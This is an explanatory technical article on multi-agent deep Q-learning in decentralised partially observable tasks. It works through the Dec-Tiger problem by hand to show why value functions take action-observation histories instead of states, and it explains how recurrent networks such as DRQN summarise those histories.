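# Deep Q-learning over action-observation histories in decentralised partially observable multi-agent tasks (Dec-POMDPs)

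## The task, the histories and ordinary deep Q-learning

Deep Q-learning over action-observation histories is a method for training a team of artificial agents that share one goal but each see only part of the situation. In Q-learning, an agent tries actions, observes the rewards that follow, and gradually learns to estimate how much each action is worth. Deep Q-learning uses a neural network to make those estimates. The standard version assumes a single agent that can see the full state of its environment. Neither assumption holds for a team with partial views, so both the network's input and the training procedure have to change.

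The usual mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, give the example of two robots that clear trash from an office. One robot can carry a small can, but a large can takes both. Each robot knows its own battery level but not its partner's, and neither can see the cans at the other end of the building. But the robots share a reward, so a good plan for one depends on what the other is likely to do.

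### The model, piece by piece

A Dec-POMDP consists of the following parts.

- A set of $n$ agents, with $i$ standing for any one of them.
- A set of states. The state $s$ is the true condition of the environment, which the agents do not see. A probability distribution $b_0$ fixes how likely each starting state is.
- A set of actions $A_i$ for each agent. The joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ collects what all the agents do at one time step.
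- A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the team takes joint action $a$ in state $s$. The next state depends on the current state and joint action alone, and on nothing earlier (this is the "Markov" in the name).
- A reward function $R(s, a)$, which gives one number to the whole team.
- A set of observations for each agent, with an observation function $O(o \mid a, s')$: the probability of the joint observation $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ after joint action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Agent $i$ receives only its own component $o_i$.
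- A horizon $H$, the number of steps before the task ends.
- A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At each step $t$, all agents choose their actions simultaneously, without seeing what the others choose. The team earns $r^t = R(s^t, a^t)$, the state changes, and each agent gets a new observation. The team aims to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r^t\right]$. If the horizon is finite, $\gamma$ can be 1.

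Strictly, "state" means only $s$, but Amato (2024) points out in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that some papers also use the word for joint observations or for histories.

The agents do not observe the reward while they act. A reward can reveal something about the hidden state, and Oliehoek and Amato want everything an agent knows to come through its observations. If a task does let the agents see their rewards, the modeller should include them in the observations. The learning algorithm does need the reward, to judge what the agents did. The model also has no separate channel for messages. Agents can still communicate if, for example, one can mark a blackboard and another can see the mark, but the mark means only what the team's policies make it mean.

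### Dec-Tiger

In *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, Nair, Tambe and colleagues adapted a single-agent puzzle into a two-agent problem now called Dec-Tiger. The agents face two doors, left and right. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and treasure is behind the other, so there are two states. Each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. When both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Their errors are independent, so both hear correctly with probability 0.7225. If either agent opens a door, the sounds that follow are random and carry no information.

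The rewards, as Oliehoek and Amato list them, depend on the joint action and the state:

| One agent | Other agent | Tiger left | Tiger right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listen | Listen | −2 | −2 |
| Listen | Open left | −101 | +9 |
| Listen | Open right | +9 | −101 |
| Open left | Listen | −101 | +9 |
| Open left | Open left | −50 | +20 |
| Open left | Open right | −100 | −100 |
| Open right | Listen | +9 | −101 |
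| Open right | Open left | −100 | −100 |
| Open right | Open right | +20 | −50 |

Each agent that listens adds −1 to the joint reward. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, the treasure adds 10 and the tiger adds −100, which gives the totals of +9 and −101. Opening the same door together is better in both cases, with a reward of +20 for the treasure and −50 for the tiger. If the agents open different doors, one of them always meets the tiger, and the reward is −100 even though the other finds the treasure, which is twice the loss from opening the tiger's door together.

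In the original task, opening a door does not end the episode. The tiger moves to a random side, and the agents get no sign of this. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, the listener just hears another sound. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, remarked that it would arguably be more natural for the episode to end when a door is opened. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a variant in which opening any door ends the episode and the rewards and 85% hearing accuracy are unchanged. The hand calculations below all use this variant, because the reset makes the arithmetic longer without changing the points at issue.

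### Histories and decentralised policies

Everything agent $i$ has to go on at step $t$ is its local history, the record of what it has seen and done so far:

$$\tau_i^t = (o_i^0, a_i^0, \dots, a_i^{t-1}, o_i^t).$$

In Dec-Tiger the agents hear nothing before their first action, so $o_i^0$ is an empty placeholder. An agent that has listened twice might have the history (nothing, listen, hear left, listen, hear right). The joint history $\tau = (\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n)$ combines all the local histories, and no agent knows it while acting.

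A local policy $\pi_i$ maps agent $i$'s local history to one of its actions, or to a probability for each of them. The joint policy is the collection of local policies, $\pi(\tau) = (\pi_1(\tau_1), \dots, \pi_n(\tau_n))$. It is decentralised because no local policy has access to another agent's history. This restriction can substantially lower the best achievable expected return, as it does in Dec-Tiger.

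Suppose each agent listens once and then opens the door away from the sound, with no discounting. Each picks the treasure door with probability 0.85, so the team earns 20 with probability 0.7225, loses 50 with probability 0.0225, and loses 100 with probability 0.255, when the agents have heard different things. Together with the 2 paid for listening, the expected total is

$$14.45 - 1.125 - 25.5 - 2 = -14.175.$$

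Now let the agents pool what they heard before they open. If the sounds agree, nothing changes. If the sounds conflict, the evidence cancels out and each door is equally likely to hide the tiger, but the agents can at least settle on the same door and expect $(20 - 50)/2 = -15$ in place of a certain −100. The total becomes $14.45 - 1.125 - 3.825 - 2 = 7.5$. The ears and the doors are the same in both cases, and the whole difference of about 21.7 comes from the agents' not knowing each other's histories. (A decentralised pair with only two steps should not open at all: listening twice loses just 4.)

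A deterministic policy doesn't need the agent's own actions in the history, because an agent that always does the same thing after the same observations can work out its past actions from them. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic. During learning, however, agents sometimes take random actions to explore, so they can no longer work out their past actions from observations alone. Amato notes that many implementations leave the actions out anyway.

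The number of possible policies grows so fast with the horizon that checking them all is feasible only for toy problems. In Dec-Tiger an agent has one possible observation history at the first step, two at the second and four at the third, and it must choose one of three actions for each. With a horizon of 3 that makes $3^7 = 2{,}187$ deterministic policies per agent and about 4.8 million pairs of policies. With a horizon of 4 there are about 206 trillion pairs.

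### Relatives of the model

Simplifying the Dec-POMDP gives more familiar models. A Markov decision process (MDP) has one agent that sees the state, so its policy needs no memory and maps $s$ to an action. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) also has one agent, but that agent receives only observations and has to act on its history. A multi-agent MDP has several agents, all of which see the state. One can solve it as if a single controller chose the joint actions, then give each agent its own part of the solution, because every agent sees the same $s$. The agents that shared what they heard in Dec-Tiger were solving a multi-agent POMDP, where the joint history is common knowledge.

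In the worst case, for a finite horizon, solving an MDP optimally takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, a POMDP takes essentially exponential time, and a Dec-POMDP takes essentially doubly exponential time. The Dec-POMDP result holds even when the agents' combined observations identify the state exactly. Oliehoek and Amato conclude that the difficulty comes from the agents being distributed, not only from the hidden state.

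### Q-learning when the agent sees the state

For an MDP, the optimal Q-value $Q^*(s, a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. (With a single agent, $a$ is simply that agent's action.) These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a') \,\middle|\, s, a\right],$$

which ties the value of an action now to the value of the best action one step later. Tabular Q-learning keeps a table with an entry for each pair of state and action. After every step it moves one entry towards the right-hand side of the equation, using the reward and the next state that actually occurred:

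$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a), \qquad Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \alpha\,\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the fraction of it added to the entry.

Q-learning works in a multi-agent MDP if a joint action replaces $a$. In a version of Dec-Tiger where both agents can see the tiger, let the tiger be on the left, every entry start at 0, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. In the first episode, both agents open the right door and earn 20. The episode then ends, so there is no next value to add, and the entry for that joint action rises from 0 to 10. In the next episode, both agents listen first. The reward is −2 and the best entry for the next step is 10, so the target is −2 + 10 = 8 and the entry for joint listening rises from 0 to 4. With more episodes, the two entries approach 20 and 18. The reward for opening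 the right door thus affects the values of earlier actions, one step further back at a time.

Q-learning can use experience that the current policy would not have produced. Typically the agent takes a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value, while the update always uses the maximum over next actions. In a single-agent MDP, the table of Q-values converges to $Q^*$ if the agent keeps exploring and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

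A table is hopeless when the input is, say, an image. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN, which takes the input once and puts out a value for every action. Trained on raw pixels with the same settings for seven Atari games, it beat all earlier learning methods on six of them and a human expert on three. In the form now standard, with $\theta$ for the weights of the network, training minimises the TD loss

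$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s, a, r, s') \sim D}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-) - Q(s, a; \theta)\right)^2\right],$$

with the $\gamma$ term left out when $s'$ ends the episode. The replay buffer $D$ stores past steps and supplies random samples of them, so that one update does not consist of near-identical consecutive moments. The target network, with weights $\theta^-$, is an older copy of the Q-network that keeps the value being aimed at from shifting after every update.

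Even this first DQN did not receive the full state, because the emulator's internal memory was hidden. Mnih and colleagues noted that one screen is often not enough to understand the situation. They therefore defined their Q-function on the whole sequence of screens and actions, but gave the network only the last four frames, because networks have trouble with inputs of arbitrary length.

### Centralised training, decentralised execution

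The Dec-POMDP restricts what agents know while they act, but not what a learning algorithm may know beforehand. Most work on cooperative teams takes advantage of this through centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the algorithm learns with information from all the agents and each agent then acts on its own local history. The idea is older than deep learning. Oliehoek and colleagues describe planning in the same way, with a central computation that has the full model and agents that then carry out their parts of the plan.

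During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm can use the joint history, the joint action, the shared reward and possibly the state $s$. Amato writes that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the approach. He counts anything used in learning but unavailable during execution as centralised, including network weights that the agents share. One alternative is fully centralised control, where every action can depend on all agents' information. This requires constant communication and a choice among all joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents (ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions). The other alternative is fully decentralised training, where each agent learns only from its own history and the shared reward. This is necessary when no simulator or other central training phase is available.

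For Q-learning, the arrangement leads to two kinds of value function. A local Q-function $Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$ gives the value of agent $i$'s own actions after its own history, and the agent still uses it after training. A joint Q-function $Q(\tau, a)$ gives the value of a joint action after a joint history. It can be used only in training, because no agent has access to its full input while acting.

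## Why the value function takes histories instead of states

Agent $i$ has to choose its action from its own history $\tau_i$. If we ran ordinary deep Q-learning on $Q(s, a)$ and adapted the result for the agents afterwards, we would start from the values of a team without that restriction. The state would otherwise be a convenient input, because the simulator can usually supply it during training, it is shorter than a long history, and together with the joint action it determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state and observations.

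### What a state-based value assumes

The Bellman equation for states, with its expectation written out, is

$$Q^*(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a').$$

The maximum is inside the sum, so each next state gets its own best joint action. This is correct for a team that sees $s'$ before it acts. A team that cannot see $s'$ has to pick one action for all the next states that fit what it has observed. In Dec-Tiger, before anyone has listened, the average of the two states' maxima is 20, because the best action in each state earns 20. If both agents open the same door regardless of the state, they earn −15 on average.

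One can still try to use $Q^*(s, a)$ when the state is hidden, by averaging it over the states that are possible. The belief $P(s \mid \tau)$ is the probability of each state given the joint history, and the averaged score is

$$Q_{\text{MDP}}(\tau, a) = \sum_s P(s \mid \tau)\, Q^*(s, a).$$

Oliehoek and colleagues trace this rule to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, who proposed it for single-agent POMDPs in 1995. The rule goes wrong in Dec-Tiger even if one controller hears everything both agents hear and chooses for both. The calculation has no discounting and no step limit.

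Suppose both agents listen once and both hear the tiger on the left. The probability of this is 0.7225 if the tiger is on the left and 0.0225 if it is on the right. Both sides were equally likely beforehand, so

$$P(\text{left} \mid \tau) = \frac{0.7225}{0.7225 + 0.0225} \approx 0.970.$$

If both agents now open the right door, the expected reward is $0.9698 \times 20 - 0.0302 \times 50 \approx 17.89$.

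The state-based score for listening once more is $-2 + 20 = 18$ whether the tiger is on the left or the right, so it is 18 for every belief. A controller that follows the state-based rule therefore listens again.

Listening is really worth less than that, because the controller will not see the tiger afterwards. It will only have two more sounds:

| Second pair of sounds | Probability | Best continuation | Value of continuation |
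| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both left | 0.701 | Open right | 19.93 |
| One left, one right | 0.255 | Open right | 17.89 |
| Both right | 0.044 | Listen until the agents hear the same side | 15.20 |

If one agent hears left and the other hears right, the new sounds cancel and the belief stays at 0.970. If both hear right, the belief goes back to 0.5. The agents then hear the same side with probability 0.745 each time they listen, so the controller needs $1/0.745 \approx 1.34$ further attempts on average. These cost 2.68 and bring it back to a belief of 0.970 in one door or the other, which gives $17.89 - 2.68 \approx 15.20$. The value of listening is therefore

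$$-2 + 0.701 \times 19.93 + 0.255 \times 17.89 + 0.044 \times 15.20 \approx 17.20,$$

about 0.7 less than opening the door at once. Opening ends the episode, so its value of 17.89 does not depend on any later decision. The 17.20 assumes the best possible later decisions by someone who knows the joint history, and agents who know only their own histories cannot get more out of listening than that.

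The mistake does little harm here. A controller that follows the state-based rule from the start scores 14.23 on average, and the best controller scores 15.20. But the rule favours listening only because it postpones the choice to a step when the state is assumed to be visible, and the sound itself adds nothing to the score. Suppose the agents could also wait, for a team reward of $-1$ and without hearing anything. Waiting would then score $-1 + 20 = 19$ in both states, which always beats listening, and at the start it also beats opening a door. The controller would therefore wait forever without learning anything about the state. Oliehoek and colleagues describe this as the known weakness of $Q_{\text{MDP}}$, that it undervalues actions that gain information.

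The best controller's expected return also rises as the agents hear more, from 15.20 before any sound to 17.89 after both have heard left once and 19.93 after both have heard left twice. The value of the best action in the state-based table is 20 throughout. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) makes the same point with an agent that hears the tiger on the left ten times in a row. That history must be worth more than the empty history, even though the state has not changed.

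### One state with several values

An obvious repair is to learn the value of a state for the team as it actually behaves, with agents acting on histories, instead of for a team that can see the state. The function to learn would then be $Q^\pi(s, a)$, the expected return from taking $a$ in state $s$ and following the agents' own policies $\pi$ afterwards.

Computing this value requires the probability that the agents take each joint action in a given state. Because their policies depend on histories, finding this probability means averaging over all the histories that could have led to the state, and these have different lengths. Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, proved that the average is generally not well defined unless the time step is specified. They were studying actor-critic methods, where a learned value function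 (the critic) is used to train a separate policy, but their result concerns the value function itself. Each time step can have its own value function, $Q^\pi_t(s, a)$, but then the learner also has to generalise across time steps.

Lyu and colleagues define the missing probability as how often the agents take each joint action in a state over a whole episode, with later steps weighted less if there is discounting. This makes $Q^\pi(s, a)$ well defined, and they calculated it for a pair of agents in Dec-Tiger. Each agent listens twice. If both sounds come from the same side, it opens the door on the other side. Otherwise, it opens a door at random.

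Each agent ends up at the treasure door with probability $0.7225 + 0.255/2 = 0.85$, which is no better than after a single sound. The expected reward when they open is then −12.175, the same as for agents that listen once. With the two rounds of listening, the team's value at the start is

$$-2 - 2 - 12.175 = -16.175.$$

Now take the state-based version. The episode has three steps, the state is the same in all of them, and the agents listen in two. So in either state the frequency of listening is 2/3, and

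$$Q^\pi(s, \text{listen}) = -2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\, Q^\pi(s, \text{listen}) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-12.175),$$

which gives −18.175. This is the value of a team that decides afresh after every sound, listening again with probability 2/3. Such a team would listen three times on average. The real agents always listen exactly twice, and the state-based value has lost track of how often they have already done so.

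The gap is only 2 at the start but much larger after other joint histories. The table gives the value of listening once more and then following the same policies. In the last three rows, the policies would already open a door, but a Q-function must also assign values to actions the policies don't choose.

| What the agents have heard | Probability that the tiger is on the left | True value of listening | State-based value |
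| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | −16.175 | −18.175 |
| Both heard left, then both heard right | 0.5 | −14.175 | −18.175 |
| One heard left twice, the other right twice | 0.5 | −102 | −18.175 |
| Both heard left twice | 0.999 | 17.93 | −18.175 |

In the second row each agent is undecided, so its next sound settles which door it opens. In the third, both agents have already made up their minds, and no further sound can stop them from opening different doors. In the last row, they will both open the right door whatever they hear next. (Lyu and colleagues print 19.93 for this last case, which leaves out the 2 that the team pays for listening.)

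Both states have the same value in the last column, so no weighting of them can correct it. The first three rows also show the idea behind Lyu and colleagues' general proof that state values can be biased. Different joint histories can lead to the same belief, but policies that depend on histories can act differently after each one, so the histories can have different true values. The average of the state values under that belief is the same for all of them.

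This happens whenever agents have to gather information. Baisero and Amato use a maze with a good exit, a bad exit and a beacon whose colour shows which exit is good. The state includes the agent's position, the exits and the beacon, but not whether the agent has looked at the beacon. An agent near the exits can expect a high return if it has seen the colour and a low one if it has not, yet the state is the same in both cases. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero et al., 2026) describes a task in which a small drone uses a camera to chase another, which can slip out of view behind a wall. Whether the pursuer saw where its target went affects what it does next, but the two drones' positions are the same either way.

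The problem comes from leaving out the history, so a value function can still take the state alongside the history, as a later section discusses.

### Why the latest observation is not enough

A reactive policy uses only the agent's latest observation, $o_i^t$. Reactive policies need no memory, and there are far fewer of them to search. They fail when situations that look the same call for different actions, a problem roboticists call perceptual aliasing.

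In Dec-Tiger, one agent can always listen while the other decides when to open a door. If the second agent is reactive and opens the door away from the first sound it hears, it finds the treasure with probability 0.85. The team's expected reward from opening is then $0.85 \times 9 - 0.15 \times 101 = -7.5$, or −9.5 including the −2 reward for listening.

Suppose the second agent remembers its sounds and opens a door only when it has heard two more from one side than from the other. This takes $2/0.745 \approx 2.68$ steps on average, which reduces the reward by 5.37, and the agent then opens the correct door with probability 0.970. The expected reward for opening is $0.9698 \times 9 - 0.0302 \times 101 \approx 5.68$, so the team's net expected reward is about 0.31. The sounds are equally reliable and the first agent does the same thing in both cases, so the improvement of nearly 10 comes entirely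 from the second agent's memory.

A reactive agent cannot copy this behaviour because its latest observation is "left" whether it has heard left once, right and then left, or left twice. It should listen again in the first two cases and open the right-hand door in the third. A fixed window of recent observations, like the four frames that Mnih and colleagues gave their Atari network, helps only if it contains everything relevant.

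Amato notes that reactive policies, which use only the latest observation, can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use histories, though they can be optimal in some simpler kinds of Dec-POMDP. They also do well on some popular benchmarks, so how much memory matters in a given task has to be tested. In general, though, a single observation is not enough input for a value function.

### The joint history is Markov

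Q-learning in an MDP can take states as input because they are Markov, and joint histories have the same property in a Dec-POMDP. A joint history $\tau$ already contains everything the agents have seen and done, so nothing earlier can help predict what comes next. We must still prove that, given $\tau$ and the joint action $a$, the probabilities of the reward and the next observation are fixed and do not depend on the agents' policies.

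Suppose the team has joint history $\tau$, takes joint action $a$ and receives joint observation $o'$. Its new joint history is $\tau' = (\tau, a, o')$. Write $\pi(a \mid \tau) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i)$ for the probability that the agents choose $a$. The probability that the team reaches $\tau'$ with the environment in state $s'$ is

$$P(s', \tau' \mid \pi) = \sum_s P(s, \tau \mid \pi)\; \pi(a \mid \tau)\; T(s' \mid s, a)\; O(o' \mid a, s').$$

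The factor $\pi(a \mid \tau)$ does not contain $s$, because the agents choose from their histories and cannot see the state. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) states this as a general property of partially observable tasks: given the history, the action is independent of the current state. The factor is therefore the same for every term of the sum and comes out in front. To get the belief, one divides by the total probability of $\tau'$, which is the same expression summed over $s'$. The policy factor appears above and below the line and cancels, as does the probability of having reached $\tau$. What is left is

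$$P(s' \mid \tau') = \frac{O(o' \mid a, s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, P(s \mid \tau)}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid a, s'') \sum_s T(s'' \mid s, a)\, P(s \mid \tau)}.$$

If the agents have observed nothing at the first step, the belief is the starting distribution $b_0$. If the first observation carries information, Bayes' rule is applied to $b_0$ once. Every later belief follows from the previous one through $T$ and $O$, so it doesn't depend on the agents' policies. The policies affect which joint histories are likely to occur, but not what a given joint history implies about the state. For example, the belief of 0.970 after two left sounds is the same whatever policies led the agents to listen.

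The cancellation would fail if someone who could see the tiger had chosen the actions. The actions themselves would then be evidence of the tiger's location, since a demonstrator who opens the right door reveals that the tiger is on the left.

With the belief in hand, the expected reward and the probabilities of the next joint observation are

$$R(\tau, a) = \sum_s P(s \mid \tau)\, R(s, a),$$

$$P(o' \mid \tau, a) = \sum_s P(s \mid \tau) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, O(o' \mid a, s').$$

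Both are built from the belief and the model alone, so neither depends on the agents' policies. The joint histories therefore form an MDP of their own, in which $\tau$ does the work that $s$ does in an ordinary one, and the Bellman equation carries over:

$$Q^*(\tau, a) = R(\tau, a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid \tau, a) \max_{a'} Q^*(\tau', a'), \qquad \tau' = (\tau, a, o').$$

The calculation that gave listening a value of 17.20 applied this equation. The table of second sounds lists the probabilities $P(o' \mid \tau, \text{listen})$, and its last column lists the maxima.

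The maximum over $a'$ still assumes that whoever picks $a'$ knows the whole joint history $\tau'$, as a central controller would, though this is a weaker assumption than the previous one. For fixed decentralised policies, one replaces the maximum with the value of the joint action that the policies choose after $\tau'$. The gap between the values computed with the maximum and what a decentralised team can achieve is discussed after the training procedure.

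A learner can use samples instead of computing these sums. Whenever the team is at joint history $\tau$ in the simulator, the hidden state is distributed according to $P(s \mid \tau)$, so the reward and observation that follow are fair samples of $R(\tau, a)$ and $P(o' \mid \tau, a)$. Amato therefore gives the Q-learning update for partially observable tasks as the usual one with histories in place of states. Neither quantity depends on the team's policy, so steps recorded under older policies are still accurate samples and can be reused from a replay buffer.

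A local history does not have this property. Suppose agent 1 has heard left once and opens the right door. The expected reward is −7.5 if its partner always listens, and −12.175 if its partner opens the door opposite the single sound it heard. The expected reward depends on the partner's policy, so it will change during training as the partner learns. This is one reason to learn a joint Q-function in training, even though each agent needs a local one to act.

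### Could a belief replace the history?

The update above computes each belief from the previous one without using the earlier history, so a belief could serve as a compact summary of that history. In Dec-Tiger, the belief depends only on how many more left sounds than right sounds the two agents have heard between them. After ten rounds of listening, there are 1,048,576 possible joint sequences of sounds but only 21 possible beliefs. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) calls the belief a sufficient statistic for the joint history. A single agent in a POMDP can compute its belief from its own actions and observations, so it loses nothing by acting on the belief alone.

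In a team, the update needs the joint action and the joint observation at every step, and no agent has them while acting. Oliehoek and colleagues conclude that the agents cannot compute the joint belief during execution, even though they may know the model perfectly. (A learning agent usually does not know the model, so it lacks $T$ and $O$ as well.)

Each agent could instead keep its own belief. An agent that has heard left once gives the left side a probability of 0.85, while the joint belief is either 0.970 or 0.5, depending on what its partner heard. The agent cannot choose well from the 0.85 alone, because its reward depends on which door its partner opens, and that depends on the partner's history. It needs probabilities for the partner's possible histories as well as for the state. Oliehoek and colleagues describe a planning method by Nair and colleagues that uses such a belief. The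 method holds the other agents' policies fixed and solves a POMDP for the remaining agent, in which the hidden state consists of $s$ and the others' observation histories. The agent's belief then grows with the length of the episode, and it becomes wrong as soon as another agent changes its policy.

A central learner that knows the model can use the joint belief during training, but the belief does not always determine the value of decentralised policies. In Lyu and colleagues' table, the belief is 0.5 in two cases where each agent has heard two sounds, yet listening is worth −14.175 in one and −102 in the other. The belief is enough to predict the state, and a controller that chooses joint actions needs nothing more. But decentralised agents each act on what they have heard, so the value of their policies also depends on which agent heard which sounds.

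### How fast histories multiply

The drawback of using histories is that their number grows exponentially with time. At step $t$, agent $i$ has $(|A_i||O_i|)^t$ possible action-observation histories, where $|A_i|$ and $|O_i|$ are its numbers of actions and observations. The original Dec-Tiger, where the tiger moves after a door opens and the episode continues, has only two states, but each agent has $6^t$ possible histories. After ten steps, that is about 60 million histories per agent and $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ joint histories.

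A table of Q-values is impractical at this size. A history gets longer at every step, so the learner can't see the same one twice in an episode, though it may visit the same state many times. A table entry therefore improves only when a later episode repeats the same actions and observations exactly.

Finding the best joint policy is harder still. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete, which is the basis for its doubly exponential worst case. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a NEXP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. The infinite-horizon problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Oliehoek and colleagues show how to compute the optimal Q-function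 step by step from the end of the episode, but find that this work also grows doubly exponentially with the horizon.

This difficulty comes from the Dec-POMDP itself, so it is not a reason to prefer states over histories. $Q^*(s, a)$ takes much less computation because it solves an easier task, in which the agents observe the state. A shorter input removes the difficulty only by changing the problem. Learning methods give up exactness instead. They train a network on the histories that actually come up and rely on it to give sensible values for similar ones. Worst-case results do not show how well this works on a particular task, and there is no general guarantee that it will work.

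### Why the agent's own actions belong in the history

A deterministic policy needs only the observation history, and Oliehoek and colleagues use this to shorten the search for optimal policies. At step $t$ there are $|O_i|^t$ possible observation histories. After ten steps of Dec-Tiger, that is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, compared with 60 million action-observation histories. Why, then, should the value function's input include past actions?

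In the original version of Dec-Tiger, the episode continues after an agent opens a door, so an agent needs to remember its actions as well as its observations. Suppose an agent has heard a sound from the left twice and its partner has only ever listened. If the agent listened both times, its own two observations put the tiger on the left with probability 0.970. If it listened once and then opened a door as a random exploratory action, the tiger has moved to a random side and the second sound carries no information, so the probability is 0.5. An agent that remembers only its observations cannot tell these cases apart, and it may open a door when it has no evidence of where the tiger is. Remembering only observations would do no harm in the version where opening a door ends the episode, because an agent that is still acting can only have listened.

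Because agents explore, their observations often don't determine which actions they took. If an agent chooses at random with probability 0.1 at each step, the chance of at least one random choice in 20 steps is about 88%. The learner also can't always work out the missing actions from the current policy, because the replay buffer holds episodes from many earlier policies. Two of these episodes may contain the same observations but different actions.

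## Summarising a history with a recurrent network

A local history gets longer at every step, but a neural network has a fixed number of inputs. A recurrent network deals with this by reading the history one step at a time. It keeps a hidden vector $z_i$, a list of numbers whose length never changes, and at each step it computes a new hidden vector from the old one, the agent's last action and its latest observation:

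$$z_i^t = f(z_i^{t-1}, a_i^{t-1}, o_i^t).$$

The previous hidden vector depends on everything before it, so $z_i^t$ depends on the whole of $\tau_i^t$. The function $f$ is the same at every step.

Dec-Tiger has a summary simple enough to write by hand. In the pair of policies described earlier, one agent always listens and the other opens a door once it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. The second agent only needs to track the number of left sounds so far minus the number of right sounds. Here $f$ adds 1 after a left sound and subtracts 1 after a right sound, and the agent opens the right door at 2 and the left door at −2. The history can grow without limit before that happens, but the summary takes only five values. A recurrent network has to learn such an $f$ from data, together with the mapping from the summary to Q-values.

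### One agent's network at one time step

When agent 1 in Dec-Tiger has just listened and heard the tiger on the left, its input is a list of seven numbers: two for the observation (1, 0 for left), three for the previous action (1, 0, 0 for listening) and two for the agent's label (1, 0 for agent 1). At the first step the agent has no observation or previous action, so those five entries are 0. The hidden vector usually also starts at 0. One or more ordinary layers turn the input into a vector $x$.

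The recurrent cell then combines $x$ with the old hidden vector. A common choice is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. Leaving out the agent's index and the constant terms, it computes

$$u = \sigma(W_u x + U_u z^{t-1}), \qquad g = \sigma(W_g x + U_g z^{t-1}),$$

$$c = \tanh\big(W_c x + U_c (g \odot z^{t-1})\big), \qquad z^t = (1-u) \odot z^{t-1} + u \odot c.$$

The $W$ and $U$ matrices are learned weights, $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $c$ is a candidate for the new summary. Where an entry of $u$ is close to 0, the old number stays almost unchanged, so a sound from the first step can still affect a choice much later. Where an entry of $u$ is close to 1, the candidate replaces the old number. The gate $g$ controls how much the old vector influences the candidate.

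Finally, a linear layer turns $z_i^t$ into one Q-value per action (three in Dec-Tiger), $Q_i(\tau_i^t, \cdot) = W_q z_i^t$. The agent takes the action with the highest value, except for occasional random actions during training. If $x$ and $z$ have 64 entries each, the GRU has about 25,000 weights, however long the episode is.

Agents in a team often share the same network weights. Each agent still runs its own copy of the network on its own observations and keeps its own hidden vector, so execution stays decentralised. With shared weights, an episode with five agents supplies five training sequences for one network, and the number of weights barely grows with the team. An early example is the deep distributed recurrent Q-network (DDRQN), which Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2016. According to *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Esslinger, Platt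 and Amato, 2022), DDRQN extended recurrent Q-learning to several agents, shared weights between them and took past actions as input.

Without a label, though, two agents with the same weights and the same history compute the same Q-values and make the same greedy choice. In Dec-Tiger, they cannot divide the work so that one always listens and the other opens the door, because they would have to act differently after each had heard two left sounds. The label gives the shared network a different input for each agent, so it can learn separate roles where they help and the same behaviour elsewhere, though one set of weights has to represent every role.

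### The deep recurrent Q-network

The design comes from single-agent work. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, replaced the first fully connected layer of Mnih and colleagues' Atari network with a long short-term memory (LSTM), an older gated cell that does the same job as a GRU. Earlier reinforcement learning work had used LSTMs, but on small tasks with a few hand-picked features or with a different kind of learning algorithm. The new network, DRQN, learned from pixels and received one screen per step instead of the last four.

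A single screen of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Hausknecht and Stone made the task harder by blanking out the whole screen with probability 0.5 at every step. They trained DRQN's LSTM on ten-step sequences and compared DRQN with an ordinary DQN that received the last ten screens at once, so both networks learned from equally long histories. DRQN scored 12.1 on average and the DQN scored −9.9, on a scale from −21 to 21.

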